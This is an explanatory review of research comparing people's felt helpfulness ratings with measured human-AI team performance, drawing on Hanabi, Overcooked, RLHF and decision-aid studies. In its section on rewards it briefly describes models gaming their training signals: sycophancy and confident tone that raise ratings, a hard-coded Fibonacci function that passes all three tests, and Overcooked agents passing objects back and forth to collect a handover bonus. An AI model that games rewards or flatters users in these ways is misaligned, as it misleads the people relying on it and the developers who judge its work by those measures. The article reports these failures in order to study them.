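# Felt helpfulness and measured team performance in human-AI collaboration

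## Two ways to judge whether an AI helped

There are two ways to judge whether an AI system helped someone write, program, diagnose a patient or answer a customer. One is to ask the person, and the other is to score what the person and the AI produced together. Researchers who study human-AI collaboration use both, often in the same experiment. The results disagree often enough that it matters which one a buyer or regulator relies on, and it matters even more to developers, who can train the next model on either.

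Felt helpfulness is what people report about an AI's help, through ratings, preferences, satisfaction or estimates of time saved. Measured team performance is how well the human and the AI do together, scored without asking them, using measures such as points in a game, correct diagnoses, time taken or working software. Testing the AI alone measures neither. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues for testing the person and the AI together, and for asking whether they can do what neither could do alone.

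### The usual instruments

Most studies of felt helpfulness use agreement scales, on which participants mark a number to show how strongly they agree or disagree with a statement, such as that the partner was easy to work with. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), an experiment with AI teammates in a game, used such scales for fluency (how smoothly the team worked), trust, satisfaction and the balance of work, and reports the ratings beside the task scores. Many research groups write their own items. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) offers standard scales for perceived cooperation. In its data, people's ratings of the team correlated with their ratings of the partner's competence at between .53 and .77. Because these correlations compare ratings only with other ratings, they don't show whether the scales are related to task scores.

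A forced preference is simpler. The participant uses two assistants, or reads two answers, and says which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without a tie option.

Workload questionnaires record how hard the work felt. The best known is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which came out of aviation research. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) surveyed 550 studies that had used or reviewed it. NASA's manual lists six subscales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, effort, frustration, and "own performance". The last is the worker's opinion of the result, so a workload score also partly reflects how successful the worker felt.

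Workplace surveys commonly ask people to estimate how much time an AI saved them. Unlike the other instruments, these estimates use the same unit as a stopwatch, so a claim to have saved twenty minutes can be false in a way that a trust rating of five out of seven cannot.

Studies of team performance usually measure score, accuracy, time or quality. Accuracy also reveals over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Quality is harder to measure because somebody has to judge the essay or design, and as a safeguard the judge is someone other than the person the AI helped. A team can improve on one measure and get worse on another, as when a programmer finishes sooner but leaves more bugs. In *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new experiments appear, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) convert all these measures to a common statistical scale. They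 warn that this does not make a gain in speed worth the same as a gain in accuracy or creative quality. They also exclude papers that measured only how people experienced the system, so their results cover measured performance and not felt helpfulness.

People's ratings of an AI can agree with measures of team performance. In a 119-person study reported in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), teams scored higher with an AI agent that adapts to its partner than with either of two other agents. Players also rated the adaptive agent above one of those two for fluency and trust.

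### The baseline that nobody sees

A good result with an AI does not show that the AI helped, because the person might have done as well without it. Help is a difference:

help = result with the AI − baseline

The baseline is how the same person or team would have done without the AI, or with another AI. (For time and errors, where less is better, the subtraction runs the other way.)

A user who accepts an AI's help never sees how the task would have gone without it. Someone who drafts a contract with a chatbot learns how long that draft took and how good it was, but has to imagine how they would have done alone. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Nobody can observe both the treated and the untreated result for the same unit, here one person on one task, so the effect on that unit can't be observed either.

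Holland describes two ways around this problem. The first is to assume stability, for example that a machine will behave today as it did yesterday. Users do this informally when they compare today's contract with the last one they wrote unaided. The assumption is weak for mental work, because no two contracts are alike and people do a task faster the second time. The second way is statistical. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the AI, then subtract one group's average from the other's. This gives a sound estimate of the average help but doesn't directly show how much any particular person was helped. A user whose estimate differs from a trial's average may therefore still be right about their own case, but a large group is wrong if its average estimate differs from the average effect.

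Comparing two AI answers side by side solves only part of the problem. The rater can read both answers but follow only one, and so never learns where the other would have led. A hindsight rating, given after the rater has seen what the AI's help led to, has the same limit, because the rater still has to imagine what would have happened without that help.

Even in a controlled experiment, whether the AI helped depends on the baseline the researchers choose. Vaccaro and colleagues use two. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people working with AI did better than people working alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. In the 171 comparisons where the experimenters had also tested the AI by itself, the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. The group's earlier paper, *When combinations of humans and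 AI are useful* (2024), defines human augmentation as the pair beating the human alone, and human-AI synergy as the pair beating both the human alone and the AI alone. Individual results vary widely around these averages, and the 171 comparisons may not be typical of the rest. Still, a user can truthfully say that the AI helped even when the AI would have done better alone.

### Three kinds of disagreement

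"Users liked it but it did not work" can describe at least three situations, and they call for different evidence.

A user can misjudge how much time an AI saved. Suppose a report takes a user 60 minutes without AI and 70 with it, but the user believes it took 50 with it. The true help is −10 minutes (60 − 70), while the felt help is +10 (60 − 50). Both figures refer to the time saved, so only one can be right. The user could reach the same false conclusion by timing the 70 minutes correctly but assuming the report would have taken 80 without AI.

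In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured an error of this kind on small everyday tasks, such as simple sums and short factual questions. One group of participants predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot. Another group did the tasks, after being randomly assigned to work with or without the chatbot.

| Average time per task | Alone | With AI | Saving |
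|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 99.0 s | 43.3 s | 55.7 s |
| Measured | 93.7 s | 86.2 s | 7.5 s |

People forecast the time for unaided work about correctly, but they expected work with AI to take half as long as it did. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports the same pattern, with a gap of almost a minute. On the easier versions of the tasks, the chatbot slowed people down, from 60.2 seconds to 70.2. The forecasters had not done the tasks, so their forecasts show what users expect when they decide to open a chatbot, which may differ from what they would say afterwards. Errors in the same direction also occur in skilled work. In a trial by the research organisation METR, professional programmers were 19% slower with AI, contrary to expectations.

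People can prefer one AI assistant to another without performing better with it. Suppose 100 people each fill in two similar tax forms, one with assistant A and one with assistant B. With each assistant, 80 of the 100 forms are correct. When asked which they would rather use again, 75 people choose B because it is friendlier. They haven't misjudged their performance, since the question was about which assistant they preferred. Players of the cooperative card game Hanabi have also preferred one AI partner to another despite scoring about equally with both.

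In the 1990s, Nielsen and Levy's *Measuring usability* compared users' preferences with their performance in 57 studies of ordinary software. In 75% of the studies, people preferred the program with which they did better. The two measures didn't agree in the other quarter, which is enough to make popularity alone a risky basis for choosing between products.

Suppose a customer brings ten problems to a support chatbot. The chatbot solves six, and the customer gives every conversation four stars out of five. Four stars may be a fair rating of the service overall, but because every conversation got the same rating, the ratings don't show which four failed.

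In studies of software, users' satisfaction is normally only weakly correlated with their measured performance. Hornbæk and Law's *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* reanalyzed the raw data from 73 studies and found a correlation of .164 between satisfaction and effectiveness (e.g. errors), and of .196 between satisfaction and efficiency (e.g. time). Satisfaction therefore accounts for less than 3% of the variation in effectiveness (.164 squared). The two kinds of performance measure, effectiveness and efficiency, were also only weakly correlated with each other, at .247.

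A user's estimates of the time an AI saved can be badly wrong and still rank the tasks perfectly. This happens if the user overstates the saving by exactly twenty minutes on every task. Those estimates would mislead a manager deciding whether to buy the tool, but they would work quite well for telling the AI's better answers from its worse ones.

A gap between felt and measured helpfulness does not always mean that the user is mistaken. Relief, comfort and a sense of control are benefits in themselves, and timing a task does not measure them. In the experiment that produced the table above, participants who worked with the chatbot saved hardly any time but reported less effort afterwards, 1.74 against 2.36 on a seven-point scale. But in a separate study from the same research, where participants could choose whether to use AI, those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who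 did not, though they may have been the ones who found the task hard. A worker who produces the same output and ends the day less tired has still benefited. That benefit can justify preferring assistant B, or giving a high rating to an assistant that saved no time, but a user who thinks a 70-minute task took 50 minutes is still wrong about the time.

### How a rating or a result becomes a reward

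Much of the later training of language models is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a number called the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward signal can be based on how helpful people felt the AI was or on how well the human and AI performed together.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly or prefer. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing someone two answers and asking which is better, and use these to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. Finally, they have the language model generate answers, score them with the reward model, and train the language model to produce answers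 that score higher. Much of the detail in people's preferences is lost, because a preference recorded on an eight-point scale is usually reduced to a choice between the two answers before it reaches the reward model. The raters are also mostly paid workers, judging answers to problems they don't face themselves. Developers can use feedback from real users as well. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT to shape its models' behaviour.

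An outcome reward is based on a checked result instead of anyone's opinion. Lambert's example is a request for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. A program runs the model's code on the inputs 0, 1 and 10 and checks whether the outputs are 0, 1 and 55. If all three are correct, the reward is 1; otherwise it is 0, although some developers give partial credit. Developers train the model by repeatedly sampling many answers to many such problems and making the correct ones more likely.

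Neither reward, in its usual form, measures the quantity this section began with. The Fibonacci test scores the AI alone and gives full reward even if the user could have written the function just as quickly. A preference between two answers compares one AI answer with another, not with the user's unaided work. The disagreements described above also affect training. If successes and failures get the same ratings, a model can't learn from them how to succeed, and training will favor whatever else raises the ratings, such as tone.

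Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". It is based on a 1975 observation by the British economist Charles Goodhart, in work on monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. Before training, answers that people rate highly are more often than not helpful. Training then reinforces whatever raises the rating. More helpful answers can do that, but so can longer answers, a more confident tone, and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Raising a signal without raising the help it is meant to measure is called gaming the signal. Lambert writes that in RLHF the reward typically keeps climbing, while the real quality of the answers improves for a time and then declines.

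Measured results can also be gamed. A function that returns the stored values 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10 passes all three Fibonacci tests and earns the full reward, but it is useless for any other input.

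## Cooperative games: Hanabi and Overcooked

Cooperative games make it easy to compare how well a team did with how its human member felt about the AI partner. Both partners share one exact score, every participant faces the same task, and experimenters can swap one AI partner for another without telling the player. Most of this research uses Hanabi or Overcooked. The best-known case of people rejecting an AI partner even though they scored no worse with it than with the alternative comes from Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints. In Overcooked, a video game in which players cook in a shared kitchen, the score is a less reliable measure of teamwork because one player can earn it for both.

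### Hanabi, self-play and cross-play

In Hanabi, players build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. The experiments below used the two-player game, with a deck of 50 cards and hands of five. Each player sees the partner's cards but never their own. On a turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a hint token to point out every card of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. The team starts with eight tokens and gets one back for each discard. It loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that fits no pile. The final score is the sum of the top cards on the five piles, so the maximum is 25.

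Because hints are scarce, good players use them to convey more than their literal content. A hint about a card the partner has just drawn often means "play it now", even though it gives only a colour or a number. Pairs do well when they share such conventions, but otherwise misread each other.

Developers of learned Hanabi agents have relied heavily on self-play, in which an agent plays with a copy of itself and adjusts its play to raise the score. The copies can drift into conventions that no outsider would guess. Cross-play exposes this by pairing the agent with partners that it did not meet in training. In 2021, Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected the published scores of such agents. One called SAD averaged 24.0 points in self-play and 3.0 in cross-play. Other-Play, a later agent, learns under a method meant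 to rule out private conventions. It averaged 24.1 with itself, 22.5 in cross-play and 15.8 with people. (Different groups tested their agents under different conditions, so small differences between these figures mean little.)

### Other-Play against SmartBot

Siu and colleagues then had people play with Other-Play, the top learned agent of the time, and with SmartBot, the top agent that followed hand-written rules. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to like it better.

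Twenty-nine adults each played a short practice game, then three games with each partner. Nobody told them which partner was which, and the order varied between players. After every game they rated twelve statements, such as "I do not trust the agent", on a seven-point scale. At the end they answered eight questions comparing the two partners. Everyone received a $10 gift card, and the top scorer received another $50, which gave players some reason to care about points.

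Scores did not differ reliably between the partners (p = 0.709). If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 71% of the time. But with 29 players whose results varied widely, the study could have missed a modest advantage for either partner.

The players clearly favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, understood it better, felt that it understood them better, and thought it more reliable. They rated the two partners equally only on mental workload.

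Some players held these views against their own results. Over three games a team can score at most 75 points, and four players had these totals:

| Player | With Other-Play | With SmartBot | Preferred partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 35 | SmartBot, strongest possible answer |
| 6 | 57 | 28 | SmartBot, strongest possible answer |
| 19 | 68 | 48 | SmartBot, strongest possible answer |
| 2 | 68 | 54 | SmartBot, one step below the strongest |

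Players 20, 6 and 19 each scored 24 out of 25 in at least one game with Other-Play. Players 20 and 6 played with SmartBot second, when practice should have helped them (players in general did better in their second set of games), but they still scored less with it. However, Siu and colleagues picked out these three players for their high scores with Other-Play. The player with the widest gap between scores with the two agents, 57 points, did better with SmartBot, but the players with the next four widest gaps all did better with Other-Play.

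Most of these answers are preferences, so the scores can't show them to be wrong. The question of which agent was the better Hanabi player was closer to a factual one, and players favoured SmartBot there too. The scores don't support that judgment, but they don't disprove it either, because a good human player may have made up for a weak partner. The ratings after each game suggest that players found it hard to judge an agent's skill. Players agreed slightly more that the team was playing well when the score was higher (r = 0.275), but their ratings of the agent's play and of their own were not significantly correlated with the score.

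Many complaints concerned hints. One player said of Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Other-Play's training does not remove every private convention. Some versions use a colour hint to mean that the partner should discard the fifth card, which a human could learn only by long observation. The training also assumes a partner trained for the same purpose, whereas human players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss it afterwards. In an account of the study by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, one player called SmartBot "dumb but workable" and another blamed Other-Play's play for a headache. According to the same account, all 29 participants clearly preferred SmartBot, but the tests in the paper establish only that the average answer clearly favoured it.

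Workload ratings came out even because some players had stopped trying to cooperate with Other-Play and so reported little mental effort. Low workload is normally considered a benefit in a tool, so workload ratings alone could have made Other-Play look like a better partner than it was.

The dislike came mainly from experienced players. Siu and colleagues separated the 19 people who rated their own Hanabi experience above 5 out of 7 from the ten who did not. The two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings, but the experts rated Other-Play lower than the novices did on all five statements that the researchers compared, and by more than a standard deviation on four of them. One explanation is that experts decide by recognising familiar situations, and a partner with unfamiliar habits makes that knowledge useless. The researchers support this by noting that experience went with higher scores in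 SmartBot games (r = 0.247) but not significantly so in Other-Play games (r = 0.188). Those two correlations are too close together to be strong evidence. The experts' dislike is still a practical worry because, as Siu told the laboratory, the navy would give an AI assistant for missile defence to people with 25 years of experience, not to trainees.

### What predicts a good rating

The 2021 experiment compared only two partners, so it could not isolate what made people dislike a partner. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, using eight Hanabi bots and 241 people. Each person played four games with one bot and four with another, knowing them only as the first and second bot. The first game with each bot was a warm-up. Players earned $5 for finishing, plus $1 for every point of their average score.

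After each set of games, the players rated their partner, and the researchers added six of the answers into a teamwork rating from 0 to 35. The six items cover teamwork, understanding the bot's intentions, feeling understood by it, trust, predictability, and how well the team would do in future. Half of them concern how well the partners understand each other, so a bot can get a high rating by being easy to follow as well as by being useful.

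The researchers also had the bots play with one another and computed measures of each bot's play that don't require human players. If such a measure predicted people's ratings, developers could use it in a training reward. The table gives the main correlations with the teamwork rating, first for all eight bots and then without RandomBot, which picks legal moves at random.

| Measure | All bots | Without RandomBot |
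|---|---|---|
| Score of the human and bot together | .350 | .203 |
| Bot's score in self-play | .447 | .168 |
| Score with separately trained versions of itself | – | .234 |
| Score with other kinds of bot | .370 | .047 (not significant) |
| Variety of its moves | −.086 (not significant) | .301 |
| Variety of its responses to a partner's moves | .466 | .233 |
| Link between one player's move and the next | .517 | .332 |
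| How often it discards a plainly playable card | −.447 | −.200 |

People rated the seven competent bots only slightly higher when the team scored more. The correlation was .203, so the team's score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Ten extra points per game, which is most of the way from a poor result to a good one, went with only two extra points on the 35-point rating scale, even though participants earned a dollar for each game point. The correlation is close to the .164 that Hornbæk and Law found between satisfaction and effectiveness in ordinary software.

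Siu and colleagues write that a bot's average score with other AI predicts how people will rate it better than its average score with humans does. For self-play, this holds only when RandomBot is included in the data. RandomBot scores about one point a game with itself and received the lowest ratings, so almost any measure of competence that sets it apart will correlate with the ratings. Without it, the self-play correlation falls to .168, below the .203 for the human-AI score. The correlation for scores with separately trained versions of the same bot is slightly higher, at .234. But that figure covers a different set of partners, because it excludes the two remaining rule-based bots, SmartBot and HolmesBot, which were not trained.

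The measures of how a bot spreads its moves did better. For variety, the researchers used entropy:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of the bot's turns on which it makes move x, out of 20 possible moves. H is zero for a bot that always makes the same move and highest for one that makes all 20 equally often. The measure with the highest correlation is how much knowing one player's move helps to predict the next. For this measure, the researchers fitted a hump-shaped curve, on which ratings peak at a middling value.

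The small number of bots seriously limits these results. Everyone who played with a given bot shares its single entropy value, so several hundred ratings rest on just seven different values once RandomBot is excluded. The three bots with the most varied moves all belong to the Off-Belief family, which people rated highly. These three also have the weakest links between consecutive moves, so the correlation could reflect the variety of their moves or anything else that Off-Belief bots have in common. The human-AI score varies from player to player and includes the luck of the deal, which lowers its correlation, so it can't be fairly ranked against measures that take a single averaged value for each bot. The study firmly shows that score is a weak guide to ratings, but it can't show which property of a bot is a better one.

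The evidence on visibly bad moves is stronger, because part of it came from the players, who could click a button to mark their partner's last move as questionable. The researchers defined two kinds of move that are bad by any standard when judged over a single turn: discarding a card that the hints have shown fits a pile, and playing a card that the hints have shown doesn't. In games between bots, the competent ones made each of these mistakes on roughly 1% of turns or fewer. In games with people, the first mistake accounted for 13% of the clicks that followed a bot's discard, and the second for 43% of the clicks that followed a bot's play. The two sets of figures come from different games, so they can't be combined into a ratio, but the players were plainly noticing these moves.

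How much such a move lowers the teamwork rating is less certain. Siu and colleagues estimate that each one-percentage-point rise in the rate of discarding playable cards is associated with a drop of 9 points out of 35 in the rating. Only RandomBot came near a rate of 1%. The other bots ranged from 0 to 0.5%, and the estimated drop over that range is about 4.5 points. Playing unplayable cards shows the expected negative relation with the rating only when the researchers exclude HolmesBot as well as RandomBot.

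A good move can also look bad. When the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, commentators thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but later analysis showed that it was excellent. An opponent doesn't need the human player's trust, but a program that makes such a move as a partner loses trust at once, while the benefit may come many turns later or go unrecognised.

### Learned partners that people liked

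Off-Belief agents are the main evidence that people can like learned partners, and that agents can get both good scores and good ratings. These agents learn in levels. The first level acts on the literal information in the game and reads no convention into a partner's moves. Each later level assumes a partner who plays like the level below it. Siu and colleagues tested levels one, two and four. Level four had the highest self-play score of all the bots, 24.2, and people gave the family some of the best ratings.

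People also scored higher with the Off-Belief agents than with Other-Play or Any-Play, another learned agent. When the agents played with unfamiliar bots, the order reversed, with Other-Play and Any-Play averaging just over 16 points and the Off-Belief agents between 12.5 and 14.8. The players' ratings agreed with their own scores, so a developer who chose an agent by its results with other bots would have picked one that people scored lower with and liked less.

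Participants rated SmartBot and Other-Play similarly in 2025. Siu and colleagues describe this as broadly in line with their earlier work, but it is hard to reconcile with the clear preference for SmartBot in 2021. The difference in players may explain the change. In 2021, about two thirds of the participants counted as experts, and the novices rated the two agents similarly. In 2025, only 93 of the 241 participants rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or higher out of 7, and a large group had never played.

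Unlike those two experiments, one of the studies used to develop the rating scales in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* included a human partner for comparison. Ninety-four students each played two games with another student, two with a rule-based agent called Piers and two with a learned agent called Rainbow. After playing with each partner, they completed a draft of the Perceived Cooperativity Scale. It had 15 statements about the partner, such as that it "made clear what it wanted to achieve", each rated from 1 to 6. The researchers later dropped one statement that had worked poorly. The statements are based on qualities of a good partner in joint work, such as showing one's intentions, being predictable and responding to direction. The human partner averaged 4.1, Piers 3.7 and Rainbow 2.4.

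The students found out whether their partner was a person or a machine just before they filled in the scale, so the label may account for some of the human's narrow lead. It can't account for the far wider gap between the two machines. That gap resembles the 2021 result, but the students may have rated Rainbow low simply because it played poorly. Rainbow had learned the game by playing with Piers, and agents trained with a single partner tend to make more mistakes and lose more games with anyone else. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* leaves the relation between the scale and task performance to later research, so these data don't show whether the students' feelings about their partners matched their scores in the game.

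On a second questionnaire, the Teaming Perception Scale, the students rated their own contribution and support almost the same with every partner (4.5 with a human, 4.7 with Piers and 4.6 with Rainbow). With Rainbow, students who rated its competence lower tended to rate themselves higher (a correlation of −.36). Hanabi forces everyone to cooperate, which leaves little room for real differences in effort, and the students' answers to the three statements about themselves were not very consistent with one another. Even so, asking people how much they contributed seems a poor way to detect a bad partner.

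### A score that one cook can earn

Hanabi guarantees that both partners take turns, but Overcooked does not. In Overcooked, two cooks move around a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup. Both receive the same reward for each delivery. In some kitchens a single cook can do all of this, so the team can still score when the other cook stands still or gets in the way.

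The team score lacks a baseline, in the sense used in the previous section. If a human delivers four soups beside an idle AI and would have delivered four alone, the AI has not helped, but the pair gets the same score as one in which each partner delivered two.

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, set out to measure the cooperation itself. Their method works on the record of a finished round, in five steps:

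1. Turn every moment of the game into a list of facts that are true at that moment, such as "the counter is empty" or "the soup is ready".
2. Describe every action by the facts it requires, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. Putting an onion on the counter makes "onion on counter" true, and picking it up requires that fact.
3. Find each pair of actions by different players in which the first makes true what the second requires. In symbols, add(*a*) ⊆ pre(*b*), where *a* is the giver's action and *b* the receiver's later one. Biswas and colleagues call such a pair an interdependence.
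4. Follow the object to the end of the round and check whether it became part of the goal. An onion that ends up in a delivered soup passes, and one that stays on the counter fails.
5. Check that the object did not go round in a circle. The giver must not get it back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before.

An interdependence that passes both checks is "constructive", and the measure is the number of these, called useful handovers here, in a round. The last check matters in practice because agents can hand objects over without making progress. *Beyond Partner Diversity* rewarded Overcooked agents directly for handovers, and some learned to pass objects back and forth, which raised the reward without bringing the soup any closer to completion.

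Teams can earn the same score with very different amounts of cooperation. In a test without humans, Biswas and colleagues had agents from several training methods play with copies of themselves in Counter Circuit, a kitchen where cooperation is optional. Agents trained by two of the methods, COLE and HSP, both scored 120, but the COLE pair made 10.2 useful handovers per round and the HSP pair made 1.8.

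They then recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot. Each participant played 16 rounds with different AI partners and answered six questions after every round. Besides Counter Circuit, the study used Forced Coordination, a kitchen where neither cook can make soup alone. An "offer" is an action by the human that the AI could have built on, typically leaving an onion on the counter. The averages with human players were as follows.

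| Agent | Score, optional | Useful handovers, optional | Offers not taken up, optional | Score, required | Useful handovers, required | Offers not taken up, required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

Score and useful handovers correlated at .81 where cooperation was necessary, which made the score a good guide to cooperation there, but at only .19 where it was optional. All four methods train an agent to raise the score with a varied set of simulated partners, and in Counter Circuit an agent can do that by working alone. Biswas and colleagues then replaced the human with a script that kept putting onions on the counter for the agent to cook. The HSP and FCP agents used none of the onions, and the team scored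 zero. The COLE agent scored 36 with 0.6 useful handovers per round, compared with the 4.4 that full cooperation with the script would have produced.

The measure counts only cooperation that passes through an object or some other change in the kitchen. Two cooks who silently split the work, each making whole soups at separate pots and staying out of the other's way, make no handovers, though many people would call that good teamwork. The measure can also overcount offers, because a player may put an onion down only to free their hands.

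### Cooperation that players felt

After each round in Counter Circuit, players rated how far they agreed that their partner had responded to their attempts to work together, and that it had attempted to work with them. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral, the averages were 3.33 and 3.31, both significantly above neutral. Biswas and colleagues compare these ratings with what happened in the game, where the agents left at least 70% of offers unanswered and there was hardly more than one useful handover a round. They conclude that players perceived cooperation that their teams did not practise.

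The contrast is real but smaller than it sounds. An average of 3.3 is a third of a step above "neither agree nor disagree". The significance tests treat 169 ratings as independent, but they came from a few dozen people who each rated many rounds, so small differences look more certain than they are. Players who felt that their partner was cooperating may also have been thinking of behavior that the measure omits, such as giving way in a narrow passage. The ratings also differed between kitchens in the expected direction, with players finding their partners more responsive in Forced Coordination, where the agents took up about 60% of offers, than in Counter Circuit. Because the comparison is between averages, it doesn't show whether individual players gave higher ratings to rounds with more handovers.

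An Overcooked agent that took up two offers in a hundred should have drawn clear disagreement from anyone who was watching for a response. Average ratings this close to the middle suggest that many players weren't watching or couldn't tell. In a busy kitchen, a player sees an onion disappear from the counter or soup arrive, and has little time to work out who did what. Hanabi stops after every move, and the partner's move is the only thing to look at. This may be why Hanabi players rated a partner so harshly even though they scored well with it, while Overcooked players gave mildly favorable ratings to partners that did little with them. No experiment has tested this explanation by giving the same people both games.

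*Beyond Partner Diversity* tested people only in kitchens where a high score requires coordination, which makes the score more informative. Its method, influence-based team steering, trains an agent in three stages. First, a group of simulated teams learns to play, and each agent earns a bonus when its action makes a teammate more likely to follow up usefully. Second, a separate model learns to recognise which of these teams a stretch of play resembles. Third, the final agent earns a bonus whenever play shifts towards the style of the higher-scoring teams.

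Ten of the thirty participants played alone with an AI, and the other twenty played in pairs, with an AI as the third cook. Each person or pair played in three kitchens with the steered agent and with MEP and GAMMA, two agents trained to work with a wide variety of partners. In Pipeline, where soup needs a long chain of steps, single players averaged 251 points with the steered agent, 217 with MEP and 174 with GAMMA. In the three-cook version of Forced Coordination, pairs averaged 479, 435 and 423 respectively. The steered agent's leads over MEP and GAMMA in these two kitchens were statistically significant. The other eight of the twelve planned comparisons showed no significant difference, but with only ten players or ten pairs in each, this is weak evidence either way.

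Despite the higher scores, people still reported in the questionnaires that they trusted their machine teammates less than their human teammates. They may still have liked the steered agent better than the other two machines, since this finding only compares machines with humans. Ratings and scores can improve together when one AI replaces another, as they did in the 119-person study of an adaptive partner and with the Off-Belief agents in Hanabi.

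## Decision aids that explain themselves or make people think first

In Hanabi and Overcooked, the AI is a player, whereas a decision aid only recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. Researchers can therefore measure whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice, which a team score doesn't show. They have tried to improve those choices by adding an explanation to the recommendation, or by making people think before they see it. People tend to rate explanations well even when their decisions don't improve. Making people think first helps them catch more of the AI's mistakes, but some of those who benefit most from it like it less.

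### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

In the standard experiment, participants answer questions with known answers, such as whether a plate of food is more than 30% fat. An AI recommends an answer to each, and the participant then decides. The researchers control how often the AI is right, either by choosing the questions or by writing its answers. Some participants work without the AI, as a baseline, and the rest use different versions of the aid and rate it afterwards.

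Overall accuracy combines two separate scores:

overall accuracy = p × A(right) + (1 − p) × A(wrong)

Here p is the share of the AI's recommendations that are right, A(right) is participants' accuracy when the recommendation is right, and A(wrong) is their accuracy when it is wrong. A low A(wrong) is usually a sign of over-reliance, though people can also reject the AI's wrong answer and pick another wrong one. Because p is usually well above one half, an aid can greatly improve A(wrong) but barely change overall accuracy.

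### The explanations people preferred

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, asked people to judge the fat content of 24 photographed meals with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Sixty-five participants saw two kinds of explanation, each for half of the meals. One listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed four photographs of meals it had identified as similar.

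| | Ingredient list | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who trusted this AI more | 65% | 35% |
| Participants who found it more helpful | 68% | 32% |
| Participants who preferred it overall | 63% | 37% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

Most people preferred the ingredient list, but they caught more of the AI's errors with the photographs. The formula above gives overall accuracies of 73% and 74%, so reporting only the overall score would have hidden this difference. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, an error people could notice by comparing the photographs. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the ingredient list took more effort to check, so people followed the AI without checking.

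The preference also depended on the task. A common shortcut for testing explanations is to have people predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own. When another 183 people did this, 62% preferred the photographs, but their accuracy was 64% with either explanation. A developer who used this shortcut would have chosen the photographs, which expose more errors, but only by luck, because the accuracy scores didn't favour them.

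Explanations helped somewhat in this experiment. People who saw them answered 74% of the questions correctly, compared with 68% for people who saw only the recommendation. Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, which is a small sample of each person's judgment, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

### Explanations that persuade

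Many early studies found that explanations improved people's accuracy, but they used an AI that was much more accurate than the people. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their scores. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, without an explanation.

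On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words explaining it scored 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. For book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes in those reviews unaided, which may have made them wary of it.

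Helpfulness ratings rose more clearly than accuracy. Some participants saw expert-written explanations that gave reasons for the AI's answer and, when the AI was not confident, for its second choice too. A larger share of participants called the AI's help useful with these explanations than with its confidence alone: 70% against 57% for beer reviews, 65% against 49% for book reviews, and 63% against 45% for the LSAT.

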